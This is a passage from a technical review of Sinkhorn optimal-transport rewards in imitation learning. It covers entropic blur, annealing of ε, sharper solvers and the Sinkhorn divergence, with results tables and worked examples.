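| Hopper, 2 | SIL, fixed cost | 0.036 | 265 |
| HalfCheetah, 32 | SIL, learned cost | 0.685 | 4,796 |
| HalfCheetah, 32 | SIL, fixed cost | 0.424 | −1,221 |
| Humanoid, 8 | SIL, learned cost | 0.379 | 4,456 |
| Humanoid, 8 | Behaviour cloning | 0.336 | 1,462 |
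| Humanoid, 16 | AIRL | 1.034 | 4,396 |
| Humanoid, 16 | GAIL | 0.428 | 496 |

The most striking result is on Hopper, where the fixed-cost agent earned about 8 per cent of the expert's return of 3,355. Yet its distance was 0.036, about half the lowest distance any other method achieved on Hopper (0.066). If the figure is right, the agent failed at the task but reduced the distance, which it was trained to minimise, further than every competent imitator did.

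The distance of 0.036 is doubtful. With 8 and 32 demonstrations, the fixed-cost agent's distances on Hopper were 0.552 and 0.777, about 15 and 22 times higher. Papagiannis and Li also write that the fixed-cost version did badly on both measures, which does not fit such a low distance. The same table gives 0.424 ± 0.031 for both HalfCheetah and Ant with 32 demonstrations. Both the mean and the spread match to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error, so the HalfCheetah pair is doubtful too.

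If the Hopper figure is genuine, a short episode could explain it without any entropic smoothing. Hopper's task reward includes one point for each step the robot stays up, so a robot standing still for a full 1,000-step episode would earn about 1,000. A return of 265 therefore means the robot fell early. At the expert's average of 3.4 points per step, it would have lasted about 80 steps. The transport plan gives every trajectory a total mass of one, however short it is, so a robot that makes one good hop and then falls could closely match a long demonstration of similar hops, even under an exact plan. This is a conjecture, because Papagiannis and Li do not report episode lengths.

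A survival bonus is a poor explanation for the Hopper result, because the robot did not survive. SIL adds 2/L to each reward, where L is the trajectory length. This makes every remaining reward non-negative, so continuing mid-episode never yields less reward than falling. Whether the added term also rewards longer episodes depends on how the code defines L. If L is the same for all episodes, each extra step adds another bonus. If L is the length of each episode, the bonuses total 4 after doubling, whether the robot lasts 80 steps or 1,000.

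### Failed optimisation in the fixed-cost runs

The other fixed-cost runs suggest that the agents failed to maximise their reward. In Papagiannis and Li's ablation, the fixed-cost agent had a lower return than the learned-cost agent in all 15 comparisons and a higher distance in 13. On Ant with two demonstrations, for example, the fixed-cost agent's distance was 0.398, compared with 0.158 for the learned-cost agent.

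The fixed-cost agents were trained on the same ground cost that defines this distance. In those 13 comparisons, an agent trained on a different cost scored better on the distance, so the fixed-cost agent had not settled into the behaviour its reward favoured most. It would have done so if entropic bias had displaced the optimum. Papagiannis and Li conclude that the learned cost gives the policy a stronger signal.

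Blur could still explain the weak signal. The plan depends on the ground cost divided by ε, so replacing the learned cost with a fixed one also changes the plan's sharpness. A critic trained to increase the transport cost may increase the differences between costs, which would sharpen the plan at the same ε. If the fixed cosine costs were all similar, the same ε would produce a diffuse plan with nearly equal rewards. The ablation cannot separate the effect of a better ground cost from that of a sharper plan, and Papagiannis and Li give no numerical regularisation strength that would help.

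### Rankings on the humanoid

Behaviour cloning does not use the Sinkhorn reward, so it did not reach its low distance on Humanoid by exploiting that reward. At most, this result shows that the distance can favour a worse policy. Even that is uncertain, because SIL's distances had a standard deviation of 0.296 across test episodes. With 50 episodes for each policy, the gap between 0.336 and 0.379 is about one standard error, while the gap in return is about seven.

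The comparison between GAIL and AIRL is much clearer, because both differences are large relative to the variation between episodes. AIRL's return was nearly nine times GAIL's, even though its distance was more than twice as large. Neither method was trained on the Sinkhorn distance, so the mismatch is again a fault in the ranking, not an exploit.

The ground cost is a likely cause of this mismatch. A cosine cost of about 1 means that the two state–action vectors point in unrelated directions, so AIRL moved the humanoid forward through states and actions quite unlike the expert's. The cosine cost also ignores magnitude. If every number in a state–action pair is half as large as in the expert's pair, the cosine cost of matching them is still zero, whatever the transport plan.

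When the two scores disagree, Papagiannis and Li suggest that the Sinkhorn distance can be the more reliable measure, because the aim is to match the expert's distribution of states and actions. That is reasonable if the goal is to resemble the expert, but an agent with a low distance and a return of 496 has failed for a designer who wants the task done.

### Telling blur apart from other causes

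A low return after training with a blurred reward may have a cause other than the blur. In *FOCUS*, two sets of agents used the same cosine cost and ε of 0.05, but different transformations of each state's cost into a reward. On a humanoid, agents with the logarithmic transformation reached 93 per cent of the expert's return, while those with the exponential transformation reached 36 per cent. On the muscle-driven humanoid, the figures were 89 and 27 per cent.

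Both transformations rank single states in the same order, so someone who saw only the weaker runs might blame the blur, even though the stronger runs had it too. The comparison still doesn't settle whether the exponential reward was harder to learn from or favoured different behaviour. It may have favoured different behaviour because the two transformations can rank whole trajectories differently once their rewards are added up.

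Ignoring time order can produce slack at any ε, because a sharper transport plan still gives a trajectory and its reversal the same reward. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) gives an example in which visiting the demonstration's subgoals in reverse order earns the same transport reward as visiting them in the correct order. This slack matters more when a robot has to pick up a block before setting it down than in the walking and running tasks above, where the same poses recur at every stride.

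Zhu and colleagues note that many existing methods use entropic regularisation without correcting its bias. A designer cannot infer from this how often trained agents behave worse as a result.

To isolate the effect of blur, an experiment would have to vary only ε, keeping fixed such things as the ground cost, the starting states and the learning algorithm. It would need to include an exact plan among the settings, run several seeds for each, and rescale the rewards to keep them about the same size. It would then score each trained agent's trajectories and some new expert episodes under both the training ε and an exact plan. New expert episodes are a fairer standard than the recording, since no agent can repeat a recording exactly.

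| Agent compared with the expert, under the training ε | Agent compared with the expert, under an exact plan | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reward | Lower reward | The agent did not learn to maximise its reward |
| Equal or higher reward | Lower reward | Blur hid or favoured the error |
| Equal or higher reward | Equal or higher reward | The ground cost, ignored order or another feature of the transport reward |

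These readings apply to agents that do worse than the expert at the task. Some agents should also start from a policy that already imitates the expert well. If such an agent moves away from the expert while its reward rises, slow learning cannot explain the change.

No published study appears to have run this comparison. Zou and colleagues did not vary ε in their average-match baseline, and FOCUS kept it at 0.05. Shon and colleagues varied ε, but in a transport plan that chooses targets for a policy's actions, not in an imitation reward. The OOPS sweep described earlier comes closest, but its table reports only final task returns. If the trained policies still exist, scoring their trajectories against the expert's would show, without new training, whether the weaker agents had failed to maximise their reward.

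## What does lowering the regularisation during training achieve?

OOPS and FOCUS both train with a fixed ε. A designer might prefer to start with a large ε, while the agent is far from the expert, and reduce it as the agent improves. This gradual reduction is usually called annealing, and it changes the reward itself. The same term also refers to a different procedure, lowering ε between passes of Sinkhorn's algorithm while it solves for a single plan, which changes how quickly the algorithm reaches a sharp plan.

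### Annealing within one solve

Sinkhorn's algorithm needs few passes when ε is large and many when it is small. Annealing within a solve begins with the easy problem and uses its row and column factors as a starting point for harder ones. Chizat (2024), in *Annealed Sinkhorn for Optimal Transport*, analyses a version that lowers ε on every pass:

1. Rescale the rows of the table to their correct totals at the current ε.
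2. Lower ε and recompute every exp(−C_ij/ε), keeping the new row factors.
3. Choose column factors that give the recomputed table its correct column totals.

Kosowsky and Yuille proposed this heuristic in 1991, and most transport software now includes it. Before Chizat's paper, however, the only known proof that it reaches an exact plan applied to schedules where 1/ε grows as the logarithm of the number of passes, so halving ε requires squaring the number of passes.

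Chizat proves that, when 1/ε rises by steps that never get larger, the algorithm converges to an exact plan if and only if 1/ε grows without limit and the steps shrink to zero. The steps must shrink because each reduction in ε introduces an error in the row totals, and the next pass corrects only part of it. If the steps stay the same size, the error persists, and the algorithm converges to the solution of a relaxed problem whose row totals are wrong.

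Lowering ε during training trades one error against another. The entropic error comes from the remaining blur and is at most ε log(nm). The relaxation error comes from incorrect row totals and is proportional to the latest step in 1/ε. If 1/ε grows as t^κ after t passes, the entropic error falls as t^(−κ) and the relaxation error as t^(κ−1). Raising κ makes the first fall faster but the second more slowly, and they balance at κ = ½, where both fall as t^(−1/2). A tenfold gain in accuracy then takes a hundred times as many passes.

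Chizat proves that rate for an idealised sequence of plans, which followed the real algorithm closely in his experiments. His proof gives only t^(−1/3) for the algorithm itself. Ordinary Sinkhorn has a guarantee equivalent to t^(−1/2), up to logarithms, if the user picks the right ε for the required accuracy. In Chizat's tests, annealing at the best rate often did worse than ordinary Sinkhorn with ε chosen to suit the number of passes.

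If the rows are learner states, the relaxation error would also make a Sinkhorn reward penalise the worst states too little. In Chizat's idealised sequence, row i has its correct mass multiplied by exp(−αu_i), where α is the latest step in 1/ε and u_i is the row's potential. The potential tends to be high for states with high matching costs, so these states tend to receive too little mass. In an illustrative calculation using the schedule from Chizat's experiments, two states whose potentials differ by half the range of the costs would still have masses about 16 per cent apart after 200 passes.

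Chizat's debiased variant counteracts this error. It multiplies each row's target total by the row factor from the previous pass, raised to a small power, which approximately cancels the disturbance from the next reduction in ε. The algorithm can then reduce ε faster, with 1/ε growing as t^(2/3). If the remaining error is proportional to the square of the step, the total error falls as t^(−2/3), so reducing it tenfold takes about 32 times as many passes. In his experiments, a single run of the variant matched or beat ordinary Sinkhorn over the whole range of accuracies, although ordinary Sinkhorn had a separate run for each ε. Chizat does not prove that the variant converges. He also tried holding ε constant for increasingly long stretches. The error was lower by the end of each stretch but jumped again whenever ε was reduced.

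These limits apply to a user who wants an exact plan. Transport software usually divides ε by a constant on each pass until it reaches a chosen final value, then keeps iterating at that value. Once the passes converge, the plan is the one ordinary Sinkhorn would find at the final ε, because the regularised problem has only one solution. The Sinkhorn reward is also the same, so this annealing can save computing time but cannot change what the agent learns.

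### Momentum and a certificate

In *Annealed Sinkhorn with Momentum*, Chin and Schiffer (2026) study a method that cools faster still, with 1/ε growing in proportion to the number of passes. Under Chizat's theorem, plain annealing on that schedule fails to reach an exact plan because its steps never shrink. Their method changes plain annealing by using the next, lower ε when rescaling the rows and by extrapolating the column factors, adding the latest change in their logarithms to the current logarithms.

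Lowering ε and adding momentum probably work together because the logarithm of a column factor is roughly a fixed potential divided by ε. When 1/ε rises by equal steps, the logarithm also changes by roughly equal steps, so repeating its last change predicts the factor that suits the next ε. Chin and Schiffer tested each change separately on 450 pairs of 64 × 64 images. The lower ε alone made little difference, momentum alone helped, and the combination came substantially closer to the exact cost. They used the same schedule for every variant, which disadvantages plain annealing, and they note that the results might differ if the schedule were tuned separately for each variant.

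Their guarantee certifies the plan's accuracy but doesn't prove that the method converges. At any pass, the current factors give a lower bound on the exact transport cost, and correcting the current plan's row and column totals gives an upper bound. The corrected plan's cost exceeds the minimum by at most the gap between these bounds, even if the method would never converge. The certificate is conservative, and the basic method typically needed five or six times as many passes to certify an error of 0.01 as to reach it. The certificate also covers only the total cost, and two plans with nearly equal total costs can still give individual states very different rewards, as happened with the near-ties between two learner states.

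On a colour-matching problem between two images of about a million pixels each, the method took 24 minutes, while a rival solver took three and a half hours, and it found a plan with a slightly lower transport cost. The certified gap was 1.6 per cent. The table of pixel pairs has about a million times as many entries as the table for a 1,000-step episode and a demonstration of the same length, so the ninefold speed-up is weak evidence about speed in imitation learning.

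### Annealing across training

Lowering ε between episodes changes which behaviour scores best. In the two-point example under a frozen plan, each round multiplies the distance between two nearly collapsed points by about 1/(2ε), so they move apart only once ε falls below the collapse threshold of 0.5. The factor is 1.25 at ε = 0.4 and 5 at ε = 0.1. The table shows the results for a pair that starts 0.01 apart, and all the values are illustrative calculations.

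| Rounds | Separation at ε = 0.4 | Separation at ε = 0.25 | Separation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.841 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.306 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.956 | 0.9999 |
| 20 | 0.557 | 0.957 | 0.9999 |

A sharp plan is better from the start here. If an agent begins with an exact copy and spends five rounds at ε = 1, its separation falls to 0.028, and it then needs four rounds at ε = 0.1 to get back to 0.9999. An agent that used ε = 0.1 throughout would keep its separation. Lowering ε cannot separate two states that coincide exactly, although a real agent's random exploration normally would.

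For an agent that accounts for the plan's response, the best separation first overshoots the expert's as ε falls, then returns to it. If the agent matched the best separation throughout cooling, it would learn the overshoot and then have to unlearn it.

Annealing therefore needs a justification other than the two-point example. The usual one is that a sharp plan locks an untrained agent into bad matches too early, while a blurred plan would keep other matches possible.

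### What clustering shows about local optima

The best evidence for this argument comes from clustering. *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (Rose, 1998) describes a method that runs expectation–maximisation while slowly lowering a temperature, which plays the role of ε when the cost is squared distance. The frozen-plan procedure resembles expectation–maximisation for clustering, but it requires each centre to take an equal share of the data, which Rose's basic method does not.

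At a high temperature, all the centres sit at the mean of the data. As the temperature falls, they split at critical temperatures. Rose proves that a cluster splits when the temperature reaches twice its variance along its longest axis. In the two-point example, this rule gives the frozen-plan threshold of 0.5. For later splits, the rule uses the variance of the points assigned to each cluster at that temperature. *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, a Caltech thesis, calculates the first critical temperature exactly and later ones approximately.

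Rose compared deterministic annealing with the generalised Lloyd algorithm, which assigns every point to its nearest centre and so corresponds to a temperature of zero. On data from six overlapping groups, he ran Lloyd's algorithm 25 times from different random starts. 80 per cent of the runs stopped at a mean squared error of 12.5, and only one reached the best result, 6.4. Deterministic annealing reached 5.7. On a second dataset with nine groups, annealing reached 32.9, while repeated runs of Lloyd's algorithm gave between 33.5 and 40.3.

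Rose attributes the advantage to how far each data point's influence reaches. At zero temperature, a point affects only its nearest centre, so a centre cannot respond to a better position further away. At a high temperature, every point affects every centre, and cooling gradually narrows that influence. The method avoids many poor solutions, but following the best solution as the temperature falls does not guarantee ending with the best one.

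A small transport example shows the same trap. Four expert states lie at the corners of a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high, and two learner states lie at the midpoints of the top and bottom edges. An exact plan matches each learner state to the two corners on its own edge. Each learner state is already at the average of its two corners, so an agent that treats the plan as fixed leaves both states in place, at a squared-distance cost of 1. Moving them to the midpoints of the left and right edges would lower the cost to 0.25.

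In an illustrative calculation, training can get stuck in the worse arrangement only when ε is below about 0.28. At higher values, a slight sideways movement grows from round to round. If ε starts above 2 and falls slowly, the two states first meet at the centre, then separate along the rectangle's longer side and finish in the better arrangement. They separate in that direction because the variance there is 1, which puts the critical value of ε at 2.

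### How far the parallel extends to imitation

The trap depends on the learner having fewer states than the expert. If the learner had four states in the rectangle example, an exact plan could match each one to a different corner, and a frozen-plan agent would copy the expert exactly in a single round. The same is true of any two trajectories of equal length, because even a poor one-to-one matching leads to zero cost if every learner state can move directly to the expert state it is matched with.

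Real agents cannot move their states independently. An early action affects every later state, and a robot may be unable to reach the poses that a bad plan assigns to it. For example, a plan may match the first steps of a fall to the end of the demonstration. The robot cannot start in the final pose, so pursuing that match may be futile. Bad early matches like this could exist without any shortage of learner states, but Rose's experiments do not include them. A blurred plan might not help, because if the expert walks around a wall, the average of its positions may lie inside the wall.

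Critical temperatures suggest where a schedule should start and stop. With squared distance, a frozen-plan agent gains nothing from an ε above twice the demonstration's largest variance, because such an ε draws all its states to one point. For the hypothetical robot with an arm and a gripper, the critical values are 0.18 square metres for the arm movement and 0.0008 square metres for the gripper movement. During cooling, the agent would learn to move the arm long before the gripper. Even a gradual schedule would leave the gripper still if it stopped between the two values.

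A form of annealing can occur without a schedule. With high-dimensional states, the plan can sharpen at a fixed ε as the learner approaches the expert. If ε is set to a fraction of the median cost in each episode, ε itself also falls as the learner improves. A planned schedule would have to improve on these automatic changes. It may add little on the tasks that Chang and colleagues tested, where fixed values of ε between 0.005 and 0.1 gave similar returns.

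### Moving rewards and stale labels

Designers adopted transport rewards partly to avoid rewards that change during training. Haldar and colleagues note that training with adversarial methods is prone to instability because these methods keep updating the network that supplies the reward. *Teach a Robot to FISH* (2023), which trains robots from camera images, gives the same reason for using optimal transport. Lowering ε also changes the reward, but more mildly than adversarial methods do, because the designer sets the schedule in advance and ε does not react to the agent. The value function still has to adapt to the changing reward.

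In the two-point example, halving ε from 0.5 to 0.25 raises an exact copy's total reward by 0.1 although its behaviour has not changed. A training curve plotted during annealing can therefore rise when the agent has learned nothing. A value function fitted at the old ε also underestimates the rewards still to come. A uniform error would not affect the agent's choices, but a network corrects its estimates sooner for states it trains on often, so the agent may prefer a familiar action only because its estimate is more up to date.

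The problem is worse for a method such as OOPS, which stores rewards and never recomputes them. If ε falls from 0.5 to 0.1 during training, an old transition to the correct position at 1 keeps its reward of about −0.060, while a new near-miss that stops at 0.9 receives about −0.005. The error now has a higher reward than the correct behaviour, although the exact copy would score higher if both trajectories were evaluated with the same ε, whether 0.5 or 0.1.

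Chang and colleagues use a bound to justify using old rewards. If each policy is at least as good as the ones before it, the cost of an older trajectory is an upper bound on the current policy's distance from the expert. The bound still holds when ε is annealed, because lowering ε never raises the transport-only cost of a fixed trajectory. However, it becomes looser, and because it applies only to the total cost, individual transitions can still be ranked in the wrong order.

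The natural remedy is relabelling, which means recomputing the plan and rewards for every stored trajectory each time ε falls. The algorithm must store complete trajectories to do this, because a plan depends on all of an episode's states. With 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and nine evenly spaced reductions in ε, relabelling would add 4,500 solves to the original 1,000. Saving each trajectory's row and column factors would shorten those solves, because the old factors, adjusted for the new ε, are a good starting point. This proposal follows from how OOPS stores its data, and Chang and colleagues did not test it.

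Relabelling corrects the data but does not update the value function's estimates. Holding ε constant for long stretches would give the value network time to adjust, and supplying the current ε as an input would let it learn how values change with ε. SIL avoids outdated labels because it is on-policy.

### An experiment that would test annealing

A limited search found no imitation study that lowers ε during training. The choice of ε may still matter, since Zhu and colleagues list poorly scaled entropic regularisation among the modelling choices that can decide whether a transport method succeeds.

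OOPS would be convenient for a first test. One group of agents would train with ε falling from 0.5 to 0.05, and two others would keep it fixed, one at each of those values. A fourth group would use the same values as the annealed group, for the same number of episodes each, but in random order before a final stretch at 0.05. If the order matters, the annealed agents should do better than this group. All four groups would relabel their stored trajectories, and a fifth would anneal without relabelling to measure the harm from stale rewards.

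As in the fixed-ε experiment proposed earlier, the rewards would need rescaling to keep them similar in size, and every agent's trajectories would need scoring at the same ε.

Half of the agents in each group should start from a random policy and half from behaviour cloning. If annealing helps by preventing bad early matches, most of the benefit should appear in the randomly initialised agents. The cloned agents already have sensible matches, and an initial ε of 0.5 could pull them away from the demonstration before lowering ε brings them back.

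## What do sharper solvers and bias corrections achieve?

A designer can also address blur without scheduling ε. A sharper solver produces a sharper transport plan, but this tends to bring back the abrupt changes in credit that smoothing removes. Correcting the objective moves the best-scoring behaviour back to the demonstration but leaves the plan as blurred as before. Transforming the finished reward enlarges small differences between states.

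### Sharper plans and steadier credit

The most direct option is a small ε with all the arithmetic in logarithms. The column step then becomes

log v_j = log(1/m) − log Σ_i exp(log u_i − C_ij/ε),

and subtracting the largest exponent before exponentiating keeps the sum within the computer's range. Viehmann, in *An efficient implementation of the Sinkhorn algorithm for the GPU*, computes this update for many problems at once, with a memory pattern like that of matrix multiplication.

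Computing with logarithms prevents rounding failures but does not speed up convergence. In the two-point example, when the learner is close to an exact copy, each late pass multiplies the remaining error by about tanh²(1/(2ε)). Halving the error takes one or two passes at ε = 0.5, about ten at 0.25 and about 3,800 at 0.1. These figures and the other small examples in this section are illustrative calculations.

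The network simplex method needs no ε. It starts from one set of matches and exchanges partners until no exchange lowers the total cost. An exact copy then has zero total cost, but near-ties between sets of matches again cause jumps in credit.

PWIL's greedy matching pairs each state, as the agent reaches it, with the nearest expert mass that earlier states have not used. The agent gets its reward immediately, but an early state can use expert mass that would be a better match for a later one. If the expert states are 0 and 1 and the learner visits 0.4 and then 0, greedy matching pairs 0.4 with 0, which leaves the learner's 0 to be paired with 1. The total cost is 0.58, compared with 0.18 under the exact plan. The greedy cost is never lower than the exact cost and is zero for an exact copy of the expert, so an exact copy still scores best.

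Blondel, Seguy and Rolet (2018), in *Smooth and Sparse Optimal Transport*, study alternatives to entropy that include a penalty on squared masses, (γ/2) Σ P_ij². The best plan then has the form

P_ij = max(0, a_i + b_j − C_ij)/γ,

where a_i and b_j are row and column potentials. Expensive matches receive exactly zero mass, whereas entropy always leaves them a little. In the two-point example, an exact copy has no wrong matches as long as γ is at most 2. Identical learner states still get identical rows, because the penalty makes the best plan unique.

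The table compares the methods on two measures. The last column uses the earlier near-tie example, in which one learner state stays at 0.3 while the other moves from 0.29 to 0.31.

| Method | Work for n states on each side | Self-cost, two-point example | Change in the reward of the state at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn, ε = 0.25 | n² per pass, few passes | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Sinkhorn in logarithms, ε = 0.005 | n² per pass, many passes | Almost 0 | 0.152 |
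| Network simplex | Roughly n³ | 0 | 0.200 |
| Greedy matching | About n² | 0 | 0 |
| Squared penalty, γ = 1 | n² per step of a general optimiser | 0 | 0.004 |

Greedy matching looks perfectly steady only because the order of the visits determines the pairings. Swapping the order changes the reward of the state at 0.3 by 0.2. The squared penalty has the best combination here because it is as steady as entropic smoothing at ε = 0.25 and has no self-cost.

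That advantage is smaller when the demonstration is dense. With 1,000 expert states evenly spaced along a line of length 1, γ = 1 spreads each match over about nine neighbours on either side, so the self-cost is small but no longer zero. The method also lacks the simple rescaling of rows and columns that makes Sinkhorn's algorithm convenient. None of the imitation methods described above uses this approach.

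TemporalOT limits blur by restricting matches to a time window. If learner step i can match only expert steps i − k to i + k, it has at most 2k + 1 matches at any ε, and each Sinkhorn pass handles about (2k + 1)n entries instead of n². On the evenly spaced demonstration, states away from the ends have a self-cost below about 0.00004 with a window of ten steps, but it can reach 0.17 without one.

Matching is still blurred within the window, so a lag of a few steps may lower the reward only slightly. The window also works only if the learner keeps roughly the expert's pace, because a learner that runs more than k steps late cannot match the right states at all. Identical states at different times are matched to different expert states, so a value function can predict the rewards only if its input includes the time.

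### Stopping before the totals are right

An unfinished run of Sinkhorn's algorithm can create slack even when ε is tiny. Suppose the expert visits 0, 1 and 2, while the learner waits for a step at the start and visits 0, 0 and 1. With squared distance, the exact plan sends one of the waiting states to 1 and the last state to 2, for a transport cost of 0.667.

The first row step sends every learner state to its nearest expert state, so almost no mass reaches the expert state at 2. The transport cost is almost zero, the same as for an exact copy, so an agent scored at this point could skip the end of the demonstration without losing reward.

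The next passes correct only part of the error. After each row step, the waiting states still send all their mass to 0, and the last state splits its mass between 1 and 2. The expert state at 0 therefore receives twice its share, and the others receive half of theirs. The transport cost stays at 0.167, a quarter of what it should be, until the waiting states begin to shift mass towards 1. This takes roughly 0.72/ε passes, which is about 15 at ε = 0.05 and 145 at ε = 0.005.

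Stopping after a column step instead gives every expert state its full share but misweights the learner's states. The waiting states get half the weight they should, and the last state gets double. The transport cost is 0.333, still only half the true minimum.

The number of passes needed grows with the cost divided by ε, so a limit that is high enough for one task may be too low for another. *FOCUS* always makes 100 passes at ε = 0.05. With its cosine cost, which cannot exceed 2, the delay in the three-state example would end after about 30 passes. Windows of 32 steps may need more, because a shortfall at one end has to move from state to state along the demonstration.

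### Why Sinkhorn appeared to beat the exact solver

Unexpectedly, Sinkhorn plans at very small ε had lower costs than the network simplex plans in the OOPS experiments. This could be because the Sinkhorn plans did not meet their required totals or because the simplex solver had not reached the optimum. Including the entropy term in the plotted costs would not explain the pattern. With the usual sign, that term lowers the value more as ε grows, whereas the Sinkhorn costs rose with ε.

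The Sinkhorn explanation holds only if the algorithm stopped early. Chang and colleagues allowed 20,000 passes. In the three-state example, that limit would be too low only if ε were below about 0.00004, but their plans matched whole episodes and may have converged more slowly. A loose stopping tolerance or a rounding failure could also have ended a run early, and they list no tolerance among their settings.

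The simplex explanation requires only an iteration limit. Chang and colleagues cite Bonneel and colleagues' 2011 solver, which is also the basis of the exact solver in Python Optimal Transport (POT), a widely used library. POT's *Source code for ot.lp._network_simplex* sets a default limit of 100,000 iterations. If a solver stops after finding a complete set of matches but before it finishes improving them, the totals are correct but the transport cost is too high.

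This solver has failed on large problems before. In *ot.emd limitations on matrix size*, Flamary (2017) answered a user whose 3,000 × 5,000 problem returned a table of zeros, although a 1,000 × 1,000 subset worked. That failure does not match the OOPS result, because a table of zeros has zero transport cost and would have looked better than any Sinkhorn plan. The report is also nine years old, and Chang and colleagues do not say whether they used POT.

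In their training results, agents trained with the simplex plans had lower average returns than agents trained at ε = 0.005, which slightly favours the simplex explanation. Noise and jumps between near-ties could also explain the gap.

Chang and colleagues released their code, so a direct test is possible. The test would be to adjust each Sinkhorn plan until its row and column totals are correct, then recompute its transport cost. If the adjusted plan's cost is still lower than the simplex plan's, the simplex solver must have stopped before reaching the optimum. If it rises above the simplex plan's cost, the incorrect totals produced Sinkhorn's apparent advantage.

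### The Sinkhorn divergence

Even a fully converged plan with the right totals has entropic bias when ε is above zero. The Sinkhorn divergence removes this bias by subtracting what each distribution pays to match itself. Write OT_ε(α, β) for the full regularised objective between distributions α and β, with the entropy term measured relative to the independent plan. The divergence is then

S_ε(α, β) = OT_ε(α, β) − ½ OT_ε(α, α) − ½ OT_ε(β, β).

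The two-point example shows how the subtraction works. For learner states a distance s apart and centred on 0.5, the terms are

- learner against expert: (1 + s²)/4 − ε log cosh(s/(2ε))
- learner against itself: s²/2 − ε log cosh(s²/(2ε))
- expert against itself: 1/2 − ε log cosh(1/(2ε)).

Here cosh z is the average of e^z and e^(−z). The parts outside the logarithms cancel in the divergence, which leaves

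S_ε = (ε/2) · [log cosh(s²/(2ε)) + log cosh(1/(2ε)) − 2 log cosh(s/(2ε))].

This is zero at s = 1, where the learner copies the expert exactly. It is positive everywhere else because log cosh z is a strictly convex function of log z, and log s lies halfway between log s² and log 1. Moving the pair's centre by a distance d only adds d², so the exact copy is the unique best pair of positions at every ε.

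| ε | Exact copy, transport-only cost | Learner at 0 and 0.9 | Both at 0.5 | Exact copy, Sinkhorn divergence | Learner at 0 and 0.9 | Both at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.0053 | 0.166 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.0054 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.265 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.060 |

At ε = 1, the transport-only cost ranks the three behaviours in reverse order, and the divergence corrects the ranking. Under the divergence, the penalty for the near-miss stays close to the exact plan's 0.005, but the penalty for standing at the midpoint falls from 0.25 under an exact plan to 0.06, and to 0.006 at ε = 10. The correction keeps the optimum in the right place, but with heavy smoothing some large errors still receive only a small penalty.

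The divergence also removes the collapse threshold. It always falls as two learner states move toward a separation of 1, whether they start closer together or further apart. The slope is zero when the states coincide exactly, but any small separation grows, whatever the value of ε.

The learner's self-term is responsible for this. It offsets the pull towards the average match by rewarding the learner for visiting states with a high transport cost between them. The expert's self-term does not depend on the agent, so subtracting only that term shifts every trajectory's score by the same amount and leaves the bias in place.

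Feydy and colleagues prove the general result that the divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Their theorem applies to states in a compact region (closed and bounded, for ordinary coordinates) and requires a ground cost with a limited slope and a positive universal kernel exp(−C/ε). A kernel is positive if the table of its values between any set of states has no negative eigenvalues, and universal if weighted sums of it, centred on different states, can approximate any continuous function on the region.

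Distance and squared distance meet these conditions on a bounded region, but a cosine cost on raw states does not, because it ignores magnitude. The divergence cannot separate behaviours that the ground cost cannot separate.

The theorem covers the full objective, not the transport-only cost that Sinkhorn rewards add up to. Subtracting transport-only self-costs also restores the exact copy in the two-point example, but the theorem does not guarantee this in other cases. The theorem also shows that the divergence is convex when distributions are mixed by changing their weights, but an agent moves its states instead, so it can still get stuck.

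### A corrected score for each state

The divergence gives one number for a whole distribution, whereas a learning algorithm needs a reward at each step. Zou and colleagues obtain one by asking how the divergence would change if the policy placed slightly more mass at a point x. Their score starts from

A_E(x) = η log Σ_j (1/m) exp((b_j − c(x, y_j))/η),

where y_j are the expert samples, b_j their potentials, c half the squared distance and η the regularisation strength, equal to ε/2 in the convention used here. The logarithm of the sum acts as a soft maximum, so A_E is high near expert samples, especially those with high potentials.

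They compute the same kind of function, A_P, by matching the policy's own recent states against themselves, and define the score as A_E(x) − A_P(x). The solver returns two slightly different sets of potentials for the self-match, so A_P is the average of the two resulting functions.

The slope of A_E at x is the average expert match minus x, and the slope of A_P is the average self-match (the average match among the learner's own states) minus x. Subtracting the second slope from the first leaves the average expert match minus the average self-match. In the two-point example at ε = 0.5, suppose the learner's states are at 0.05 and 0.95. The upper state's average expert match is 0.858, which on its own would pull the state inwards. Its average self-match is 0.801, so the difference is +0.057 and the corrected score pushes the state outwards, towards 1.

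Between updates, the score depends only on position, so identical states earn the same reward. Zou and colleagues also compute it from the pooled motion of 1,024 robots, which makes a state's reward depend much less on the rest of its own trajectory.

If the policy's distribution equals the expert's, A_E and A_P are equal up to a constant, and every state gets the same score, including states that neither visits. The score then gives the agent no incentive to leave the demonstration, and if the agent drifts, the score favours returning to it. But Zou and colleagues divide the scores by their interquartile range, the spread of the middle half, before turning them into rewards. This could magnify sampling noise close to a perfect match, although they set a minimum for the divisor.

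### What the corrected score did for the humanoid

Zou and colleagues tested the score directly and through neural networks that approximate it. Their direct version averages scores from 16 random samples, or banks, of the policy's recent motion. One network learns only the score's relative values, and a second also learns its slope. The full method adds flow matching, which trains the network at points along straight lines between the robot's motion and matched expert motion.

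| Start of episodes | Reward | Forward speed (m/s) | Falls in 1,024 episodes | Leg movement, as a fraction of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration poses | Direct, 16 banks | 0.518 | 0 | 0.891 |
| Demonstration poses | Network, values | 0.776 | 0 | 1.089 |
| Demonstration poses | Network, values and slope | 0.571 | 0 | 0.997 |
| Demonstration poses | Full method | 0.727 | 0 | 1.119 |
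| Standing pose | Direct, 16 banks | −0.021 | 196 | 0.667 |
| Standing pose | Network, values | 0.047 | 315 | 0.387 |
| Standing pose | Network, values and slope | 0.147 | 243 | 0.703 |
| Standing pose | Full method | 0.338 | 129 | 0.754 |

From demonstration poses, the direct score was enough to make the robot walk, whereas the robot stood still with the average-match baseline. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the bias correction, because the direct score also covers ten frames instead of one and lets the matching probabilities vary with the motion. Zou and colleagues do not report training on A_E alone with everything else unchanged, which would have tested the self-term.

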